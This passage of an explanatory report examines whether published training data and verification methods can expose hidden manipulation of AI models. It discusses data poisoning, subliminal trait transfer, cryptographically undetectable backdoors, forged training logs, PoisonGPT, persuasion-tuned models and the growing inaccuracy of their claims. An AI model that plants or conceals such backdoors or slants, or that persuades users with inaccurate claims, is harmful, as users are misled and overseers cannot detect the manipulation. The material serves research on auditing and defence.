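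| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens to improve maths, code and general knowledge | The exact text, and a pool of 2 trillion tokens |
| Long-context training | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to teach it to handle long documents | The exact text, and a pool of 640 billion tokens |
| Post-training | Example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning | Separate datasets for the different versions of the model |

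Ai2 also released checkpoints from every stage, the training logs, and the code it used to remove duplicates, mix sources, train the models and test them.

The pools are useful for finding manipulation because a developer can slant a model without adding false documents, by leaving out critical articles about a company or repeating favourable ones. Someone with only the final training text might notice the repetition, but would need to compare the text with the pool to find the omissions. The checkpoints also help, because if a model starts to favour a company between two of them, investigators can concentrate on the text it trained on in between.

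Ettinger and colleagues describe a mistake that secrecy can cause. Researchers who study reinforcement learning often start from open-weight models whose earlier training data is unknown. If that data included the test questions, random rewards can seem to improve the model's scores as much as rewards for correct answers. A researcher might then credit the new training method for something the model had memorised. Ai2 removed anything from its reinforcement learning data that overlapped with data from the earlier stages, and others can check whether it succeeded because all the data is public.

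### What outsiders have found in public datasets

The best-known discovery in a public dataset concerned LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. He had identified more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a version without 2,236 of the links.

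Thiel could do this without LAION's permission because the list was public. Nobody outside the company behind a closed image generator could have run the same check on its training data. But much of the work was comparing the dataset with digital fingerprints of known abuse images that child protection organisations already had, and no such list exists for subtle advertisements. The material had also been in a public dataset for more than a year and a half, and cleaning the dataset did not change the models that had already trained on it.

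Researchers have also used open data to trace slants. Waight and colleagues, for example, searched an open dataset for Chinese state media, although finding such text does not by itself prove that it changed a particular model's answers. The most direct way to prove this is to change the data and train again. In *Pythia* (2023), Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI tested the effect of pronouns on gender stereotypes by going back to a checkpoint near the end of training, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text (about 7% of the total), and retraining from there. The retrained models linked occupations to genders less stereotypically, which showed that the pronouns in the original data were part of the cause.

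An outsider could repeat that experiment because EleutherAI published the data, the code and the checkpoints. With only the weights, researchers could have measured the stereotypes but would have had to guess their source. But Biderman and colleagues knew which words to change, and someone looking for hidden manipulation usually would not.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

An investigator with no particular suspicion might start by reading documents at random. Suppose that a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Each random pick then has a one in four million chance of being poisoned. The chance that 100,000 picks include at least one is

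1 − (1 − 0.00000025)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5%. At a minute per document, one person would need most of a working year to read that many. For an even chance of seeing a poisoned document, the investigator would have to read about 2.8 million, and for a 95% chance about 12 million, or roughly a century of full-time work. Many real datasets are larger still. With 250 poisoned documents in the 3.2 billion that OLMoTrace searches, 100,000 picks would give a chance of only 0.8%.

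Even then, the reader would have to recognise the document as poisoned. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents ended in gibberish, which is easy to spot, but a planted favourable review of a vacuum cleaner would look like an ordinary one.

Software can scan the whole dataset, but it produces false alarms. A scanner that caught all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged one harmless document in every thousand would raise about a million false alarms, so only about one in 4,000 of its alarms would be real. Zingg and colleagues conclude that training data is too vast to inspect in enough depth by hand or with automated tools.

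A random sample is much more likely to catch poisoned documents in data from the later stages of training. The post-training data of the OLMo model that Liu and colleagues describe has only 1.7 million documents. If 250 of those were poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 15 of them on average and would almost certainly contain at least one. Insiders also tend to target this part of the data. If a developer published only some of its training data, the fine-tuning and feedback data would probably do the most to expose deliberate manipulation relative to the amount outsiders would have to read.

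Published data is better for checking a suspicion than for forming one. Someone who wonders whether a model favours a certain airline does not need to sample the data, because an index like Ai2's can find every mention of the airline in seconds. But the suspicion has to come from somewhere else, such as odd answers, a leak or a look inside the model.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Searching training data for a name can reveal poisoned examples only if they mention that name. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that does not mention it. They called this subliminal learning.

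In one experiment, researchers prompted a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, without showing it the prompt about owls, and asked for its favourite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

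Cloud's team then used teacher models that gave malicious answers. Anyone inspecting the training data for the student models would have seen only numbers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the students gave unethical and dangerous answers more often, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

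Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the magazine that some meaningful references to the trait might have slipped past the filters. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but think it unlikely, partly because even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones were associated with a trait.

The effect usually requires teacher and student to be built on the same base model. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes a dataset that passed a trait from one copy of GPT-4.1 nano to another but had no effect on a model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. According to Cloud, training a student to copy its teacher in one respect pulls many of its weights towards the teacher's. If the two networks started out nearly identical, this makes them more alike in other respects too. The same adjustments would not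 have the same effect in a network with different weights.

This condition is a serious obstacle for an outsider who plants text on the web, because they would need access to the model that the developer is going to train. A developer or insider already has that access, and companies often train new models on the output of existing ones.

Subliminal learning may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open-weight models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The researchers found that the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers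 when given the system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, it did so in 13%, close to the 9% before training.

A trait that disappears when the prompt changes is a poor way to influence millions of people, unless the manipulator also controls the prompt, as the provider of a closed model does. Nief and colleagues used open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so their explanation may not apply to GPT-4.1.

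In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea so that it also worked between unrelated models. Their poisoned data, which made up the whole fine-tuning set in the main tests, survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. Checking datasets one at a time may not be enough either. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that hidden behaviour in small models can depend on how datasets combine.

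Published data is still useful, although these experiments weaken the case for publishing it. A developer that hides a preference in lists of numbers has to explain why it trained a chatbot on them. A record of which model wrote the numbers, and under what instructions, would reveal more than the numbers themselves. Zingg and colleagues include this kind of information in their definition of open data. However, a dishonest developer could falsify the record, and outsiders could not detect this from the numbers.

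### Text written by closed models

Even honest developers often cannot fully account for their data, because some of it came from another company's model. Zingg and colleagues point out that open datasets often contain text from models that are not transparent. Developers use such text because it is much cheaper than paying people to write thousands of worked solutions or sample conversations. For instance, OLMo 3's fine-tuning data includes machine-written examples of long reasoning.

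When an open dataset includes text generated by a closed model, anyone can read that text, but not the closed model's training data. Suppose a closed model wrote 100,000 product comparisons for an open dataset and slightly favoured one brand in most of them. An investigator could find the bias by counting how often each brand won, but could not tell whether somebody had introduced it into the closed model deliberately or it had arisen by accident. The developer who trained an open model on the dataset might not know either.

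Ordinary subliminal learning depends on the two models sharing a base model, so it is less likely to pass a preference invisibly from, say, one of OpenAI's models to an OLMo model. But any model can learn a slant that is visible in the wording of its training text, whichever model wrote it.

### Provably undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tool can detect certain backdoors. Better tools might still one day find much of what investigators now miss.

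"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the classifier and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

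The formal definition compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one. The honest algorithm takes the training data and returns a classifier *h*, which labels every input either 1 or −1. The dishonest algorithm takes the same data and returns a classifier *g* together with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can efficiently turn an input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ for which *g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*), so that the label flips. Now let *D* be any efficient detection algorithm that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it thinks there is a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such *D*, the difference

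|Pr[*D*(*g*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. In other words, the detector raises the alarm almost exactly as often for a clean classifier as for a backdoored one, so its alarms carry practically no information.

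The strength of this guarantee depends on what the detector has access to. Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only query the model, while white-box undetectability also covers those that have all its weights and, in this theorem, the training data.

The black-box result applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can create and others can verify but not forge. The dishonest trainer adds a component that changes the model's answer only when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find, by questioning the models, even one input for which the altered model and the original give different answers. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

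Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the model's weights, so publishing the weights could expose this backdoor. The trainer adds the check directly to the model, so publishing the training data would not reveal it.

The white-box result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. It covers random Fourier features, a method that builds a simple network with one hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random and fixed, and only the final layer learns from the data. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and procedure but replaces the random weights with ones that only look random. Someone with the weights and the training data still could not detect the backdoor, because the data is unaltered and the replaced weights look random.

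The proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called continuous learning with errors. The task is to tell an ordinary cloud of random points from one whose points gather in thin, evenly spaced layers along a hidden direction, known as "Gaussian pancakes". An efficient detector for the backdoor would solve this problem, and solving it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe that finding short vectors in them is hard even for quantum computers. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, note that later work tied the problem to lattices by a simpler route that does not depend on quantum algorithms.

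In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which raised questions about the lattice assumption. The attack works on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make encryption more efficient. It beats older methods only at sizes far beyond those in use, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The white-box theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them.

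An August 2026 paper announced a quantum algorithm that would have threatened lattice problems more generally, but fprox (2026) reports in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that the paper contained critical errors. The lattice assumption therefore still stands. So does the assumption behind the black-box result, because one-way functions exist if these lattice problems are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a white-box backdoor for another kind of simple network. It depends on a separate conjecture about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, which the lattice results do not address.

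Collins and colleagues built the white-box version of the backdoor with ordinary scientific software, and found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models in their statistical tests. Those results are weaker evidence than the theorem, which covers every efficient test and not just the few they tried, but their work shows that a trainer would not need specialised cryptographic tools.

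The theorem does not show that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in a chatbot's weights. The white-box proof depends on a layer that stays random, but a large language model learns nearly all its weights from data. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the usual kind of training. The trigger is also a small numerical change to the input, and Collins and colleagues point out that this assumes inputs can vary continuously. Loan amounts can, but there is no equally natural way to make a tiny numerical change to a word.

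The white-box theorem also does not help an outsider who poisons web pages, because the manipulator must control the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, since statistical methods can detect the traces they leave.

Most important for ordinary users, the definition covers only models that behave normally until someone with the key alters the input. A shopping assistant that favours one brand in everyday conversations falls outside it, as does a model with a secret loyalty that often influences ordinary answers, because a tester could measure how their answers differ from those of an honestly trained model. Such behaviour may be very hard to find in practice, but the theorem does not prove that it must be.

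A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers can cancel the effect of a small hidden change. The defender needs to know roughly how large that change could be. If the manipulator can make a larger change, the noise needed to cancel it may also ruin the model's answers to unaltered inputs.

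## Whether the published data really produced the model

Anyone who searches a model's published training data assumes that the developer trained the model on it. A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset but train on that dataset plus a few hundred documents praising its own products. It could also train the model as described and then fine-tune it in secret. Searching the published data would reveal neither. Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders currently have no practical way to confirm that a model's weights came from the published data and pipeline.

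### Why retraining does not settle it

Even if the published data really produced a model, training it again on that data usually gives different weights. Retraining the model and comparing the weights is therefore a less reliable check than reproducible builds are for software.

One reason is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double precision, a common format that keeps about 16 significant digits:

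(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer first has to store −10¹⁶ + 1, which is −9,999,999,999,999,999. At this size, double precision can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds the result back to −10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears.

Training adds up long lists of numbers at every step, usually in low-precision formats. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of this work split each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) found that three types of Nvidia GPU produced different models even with the same software version, the same random seed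 and settings meant to remove randomness. Such models can be about equally accurate overall and still give very different answers to particular inputs.

An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights cannot tell whether the developer cheated or just used different chips. The auditor could accept weights that are close, but a small manipulation might fit within that tolerance.

Retraining also costs about as much as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that routinely checked models this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The auditor may also be unable to buy the hardware the developer used.

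Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical training results on different GPUs. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs, rounds the results, and records the direction of rounding whenever another GPU might have rounded differently. The auditor repeats the training and rounds the same way in those cases. If the final weights still differ, the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints, repeatedly halving the disputed part of the training run until they find where they first diverged. A judge then reruns only that small part. This method gave identical weights for models of up to 117 million parameters, but the auditor still had to repeat the whole training run.

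### How OPEN-1B makes single steps checkable

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose pretraining anyone can check one step at a time. The paper *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the training software updates the weights once. Pretraining ran for 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs and used 400 billion tokens.

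Gensyn's software library, RepOps, does every sum in the same order on every type of chip. It also removes other differences between chips. Some chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, for example, so RepOps makes every chip do this. Different chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed, so RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. When the 48 GPUs combine their results, they add them in an order that a single computer can repeat.

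The replay also has to use the same text in the same order. Ordinary training software changes the order when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn instead defined one canonical stream, a fixed sequence of 4,097-token passages. Their order depends on the seed and the list of data files, and a laptop would read them in the same order as the original cluster.

Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, covering the text used, the weights and the intermediate results of training. An auditor loads a checkpoint, replays the training from there and compares hashes. Changing a single bit would produce a different hash, so a cheater can't hide changes within a margin of error. The replay software runs on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers.

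If auditors reproduce every training step from the initial random weights, they show that the published data and code produced the final model. Reproducing the steps would also block the undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a network's random weights, because anyone can recalculate OPEN-1B's starting weights from its seed. A developer that altered a step could no longer blame the resulting mismatch on rounding.

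One person is unlikely to replay the whole run. A single Nvidia H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for all of them, based on the speed that Donaghy and colleagues report for a machine with eight H100s. They therefore want many independent auditors to check different steps. Because the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, an auditor who picks a step between two checkpoints presumably has to replay every step since the last one. That could take a day on an H100 and much longer on a home computer.

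This also slows training for the developer. On six machines, training was about five times slower than with standard software, not counting the hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. With hashing included, the published figures imply that it was nearly seven times slower. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B scored 25.4 on average across a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's model. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the delay from hashing, but a company competing to build the most capable model would be unlikely to accept even a fivefold slowdown.

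The audit covers only pretraining, because Gensyn released a base model without the fine-tuning and feedback stages that insiders typically target. Fine-tuning repeats the same kind of step as pretraining, so the method might extend to it, but this release does not show that it does.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in demand for this kind of proof. Srivastava and colleagues describe its business as building a network of many untrusted GPUs, and customers of such a network need a way to check the work. In a company blog post, Ortega, Decker and Boneville promote a related product to people who pay others to run models for them. Gensyn also appears to have a cryptocurrency token, since Trail of Bits' *Gensyn Buyback-and-Burn Vault* (2026) is a security review of its software for buying tokens back and destroying them. None of this makes the hashes less reliable, because anyone can test them.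 A bigger concern is that RepOps is "proprietary", according to Donaghy and colleagues. If auditors cannot read and rebuild it, they have to rely on Gensyn's own software to check its model.

### How many steps auditors must replay

A developer that slipped undisclosed text into a few training steps would publish hashes of the altered weights. Later steps would start from those weights and replay correctly, so only the altered steps would fail to replay.

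Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, the developer altered 10 of them, and auditors replay 1,000 at random. Each altered step has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the auditors would have to replay about 26,000 steps. If the developer had altered only one step, they would have to replay 95,000.

One training step might be enough to manipulate a model. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the 4.7 million that a typical OPEN-1B step processes. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through the training data, and a backdoor planted in a single step might fade as training continued, but the developer could choose a step near the end. Auditors therefore have to replay nearly the whole run to rule out a small manipulation.

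Volunteers would also have to divide up the work. If 100 volunteers each replayed 1,000 randomly chosen steps of a 100,000-step run, their choices would overlap and they would miss about 37% of the steps. A shared list would prevent the overlap, but a volunteer could then report a match without replaying anything, and nobody would notice unless someone else repeated the work. A false report of a mismatch is less of a problem because anyone can refute it by replaying the step.

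Sampling works much better against large deceptions. If the developer had used undisclosed text in 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, 1,000 random replays would almost certainly expose it.

### Other ways to link a model to its data

Researchers have proposed several methods that avoid replaying every step. They differ in what they prove and in whom outsiders have to trust.

| Method | What it can show | Whom outsiders must trust | Cost |
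|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step replay, as for OPEN-1B | The published data and code produced the weights, if auditors replay every step | The replay software, and other auditors for the steps they checked | Training about five times slower, plus a full replay |
| Proof-of-learning | The logged training steps lead approximately to the weights | The verifier, and the developer not to have forged the log | Storing many checkpoints and rerunning some steps |
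| Proof-of-training-data | Most of the declared data went into the model | An auditor who sees the data and weights | From 1.3% of the original computing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A particular dataset and procedure produced the weights | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | Far too high for large models |
| Attested training | Particular code turned particular data into the weights | The chip maker, and the security of its chips | Low for running models on recent GPUs, unproven for large training runs |

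*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method to help the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it. The owner logs the data batches and checkpoints during training. A verifier reruns some of the steps and accepts the log if the new weights are close enough to the recorded ones. The verifier has to allow some difference because of rounding, and forgers can exploit that allowance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged logs that passed, using a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. To save work, verifiers checked only the steps with the largest weight changes, and forgers could use this rule to steer verifiers towards harmless steps.

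Proof-of-learning also had a narrower aim. It was meant to stop thieves who wanted to use less computation than honest training requires, but a developer hiding a manipulation might be willing to use more.

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal for their method, proof-of-training-data, which should catch even a developer that devotes great resources to deception. The developer gives an auditor its data, code and checkpoints. Models fit text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect gradually fades, so the auditor can test each checkpoint on 1% of the text that supposedly came just before it. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the text, the effect is missing or weaker. The starting weights and the order of the text both depend on a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document would change the entire order, which makes it very hard to invent a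 dataset afterwards that fits the finished weights.

These tests worked on models of up to a billion parameters. But the auditor cannot test how well a model fits a document that the developer never disclosed. The auditor can detect such additions only by retraining the part of the run that used them, and Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places. They also say it cannot yet detect planted backdoors. The method could expose a developer that lied about a large part of its data, but it is weak against the small additions that may be enough for hidden manipulation.

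Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays, and tested this on training runs for models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their method also lets a verifier ask whether a particular item was in the training data. That would help only someone who already suspected a specific item, such as a certain press release.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could commit to a dataset and a set of weights by publishing something like a hash of each, then prove that the declared training procedure produces those weights from that dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving as many steps as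 were used to train OPEN-1B would take more than two years, and each step of a large language model would take far longer to prove.

Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving a model's test scores instead of its training. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how the model scored on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation that the researchers measured took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could use this method to compare how a model treats two groups of people, knowing that the developer had not swapped in a better-behaved model for the test. The proof does not show which data produced the weights, and the test would miss a trigger that the auditor did not think to try. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to tie a model cryptographically to an authorised dataset without proving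 every training step. To rule out hidden manipulation, a proof would also have to show that the developer used nothing else.

Attested training runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the training code and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified. The code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. Anyone with the published code, data and weights can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed report, without retraining the model.

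Users then have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. This is especially worrying because a dishonest developer may have the machines in its own building.

The hardware is improving. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available protected environments are in ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems, the protection also covers GPU memory and the links between GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for answering questions, though, and training places different demands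 on the hardware. Zingg and colleagues say researchers have so far shown attested training to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is one of the stages OPEN-1B's audit leaves out, so a developer might combine the two methods.

A developer's signature proves much less without protected hardware. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements about a model's data, code and settings that are tied to the hash of the model file. The hash prevents anyone from passing off a statement as describing a different file, but a dishonest developer can still sign a false one.

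### What this could do for closed models

A developer that wants to keep its data secret cannot use public replay. If zero-knowledge proofs became practical to compute, the developer could use one to prove that a secret dataset produced the model without revealing the data or the weights. But the public would still not know whether that dataset was full of disguised advertising, so somebody would have to inspect it.

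Attested training has the same limitation. Zingg and colleagues say it gives the public full guarantees only for transparent models, because people need the data, code and weights to check the report. The developer of a closed model could show these to an auditor privately, and the signed hashes would confirm that the auditor was reading the data the model had trained on. Proof-of-training-data could also be used this way, within the limits of what it detects. The auditor might not need to take the data away. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The auditor would hold only hashes of the data and weights, which the cluster would use to confirm that the developer had supplied the right files.

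People who use the model through a website would also need evidence that the provider was serving the weights the auditor had checked. Open models have a similar gap, because many people download quantised copies, whose weights have been rounded to make the model smaller. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) counts such a copy as verifiable only if an independent party can recompute it exactly from what its maker disclosed. Without that check, users could be running an altered copy even if auditors had verified every step of training.

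### What a match does not prove

Even a perfect match shows only that the published data produced the model. The data itself may contain a manipulation.

OPEN-1B's data comes from four public collections, and about 80% of it is web text. Gensyn relied mainly on the filtering that the collections' makers had already done. If somebody had planted poisoned pages in one of the collections, every step would still replay correctly. An audit shows people where to look, but they would still have to recognise the poison, which inspection often misses. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an audit lets people be certain "which biases may be present".

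The developer also chooses what to include. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could commit to a large pool of data by publishing its hash, and then use a public source of random numbers to select the training documents and their order. If the draw took half the pool, a developer that had planted 250 documents could expect only about 125 to be selected. It would have to plant more, which might make them easier to find. Auditors would still need a way to confirm that the developer trained on the documents drawn. The draw would also do little to reduce a slant across a large part of the pool, such as the millions of documents matching Chinese state media in CulturaX, because a random half would contain about the same proportion of them.

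## Open models can be retuned for manipulation by anyone

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them, so even auditors who replayed every training step would learn only how the original model was made. Critics of openness therefore argue that developers who publish a model to show that they hid nothing in it also give would-be manipulators a tool that can never be taken back.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

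Altering a finished model costs far less than training one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 example conversations of 2,000 tokens each would use 20 million tokens, or one for every 780,000 in its original training. A model of this size also runs on a good laptop. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning. They also cite evidence that there is a limit to how much fine-tuning can improve a model's abilities, but a manipulator mostly needs fluent writing, which nearly every chatbot can already produce.

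The provider of a closed model can refuse requests, filter answers, limit how many a customer gets and close suspicious accounts. None of these controls works when a manipulator runs an open model on their own computer. The manipulator can also rename the altered model and build it into an app, such as a news assistant that quietly favours one party. The app's users would be no better off than users of a closed model, because the fine-tuning data behind the slant would be secret even if the original training data was public.

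In July 2023 the French startup Mithril Security showed how someone could pass off an altered model as the original. It edited the weights of GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, so that the model identified Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The altered version, PoisonGPT, answered other questions much as before, and its score on a standard benchmark barely changed. Mithril Security uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". The company was promoting its own tool for proving where a model came from. The planted error was harmless, but a false statement about a vaccine or a candidate would have been just as hard to notice. Criminals have also used GPT-J, for example in WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and convincing phishing emails (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Unbundling AI Openness*, 2026).

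Software companies fix flaws by sending out patches, but Zingg and colleagues explain why this fails for published models. Fine-tuning a flaw away is unreliable and sometimes only teaches the model to hide it, so the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. Developers have no established way to deliver the new version to people who run the model offline, and an update may break copies that those people have customised. Most software customers install a patch because the flaw endangers them, but somebody who uses a model to manipulate others has no reason to install a patch that would stop them.

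*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers can rarely enforce a licence that prohibits misuse. Meta's licence banned military use, for example, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. The paper adds that developers cannot undo the release of an open-weight model.

### Training a model to persuade

Someone could also try to make an open model unusually persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. The experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had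 no persuasive conversation.

Researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training on open models. First, they fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This increased the average shift in opinion by only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The Llama model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points on average.

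| Model | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without persuasion training | About 6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the reward model choosing its replies | About 9 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 points |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 points |

With the reward model, a small open model did about as well as the older GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the figures come from more than one experiment.

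This result is weaker evidence against open weights than it first appears. Fine-tuning the open model's weights, which requires them to be published, made no clear difference. The improvement came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The combined system would not have run on a laptop, and OpenAI could have cut off access to the reward model. A manipulator could presumably build a reward model from open weights instead, but the experiment did not test this. They would also need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions were measured before and after, which may be a bigger obstacle for a small group than the computing.

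Closed models were persuasive without any such training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions more than the improved Llama model did. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's changes to post-training. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower in the newer version. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine the training data to find out why. For users worried about hidden influence, a large unexplained change in a popular closed model is at least as troubling as a small open model catching up.

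Other ways of increasing persuasion also reduced accuracy. Using the reward model cut the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Telling a model to fill its answers with facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors were probably a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, because ordering a Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

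A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with groups that included elite competitive debaters, and reports that AI was more persuasive than even the experts. But Hackenburg's participants were paid volunteers who talked to the model for nine minutes on average. Few people may choose to spend that long arguing about politics with a chatbot, and a manipulator would have to get them to start.

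### Influence operations with open and closed models

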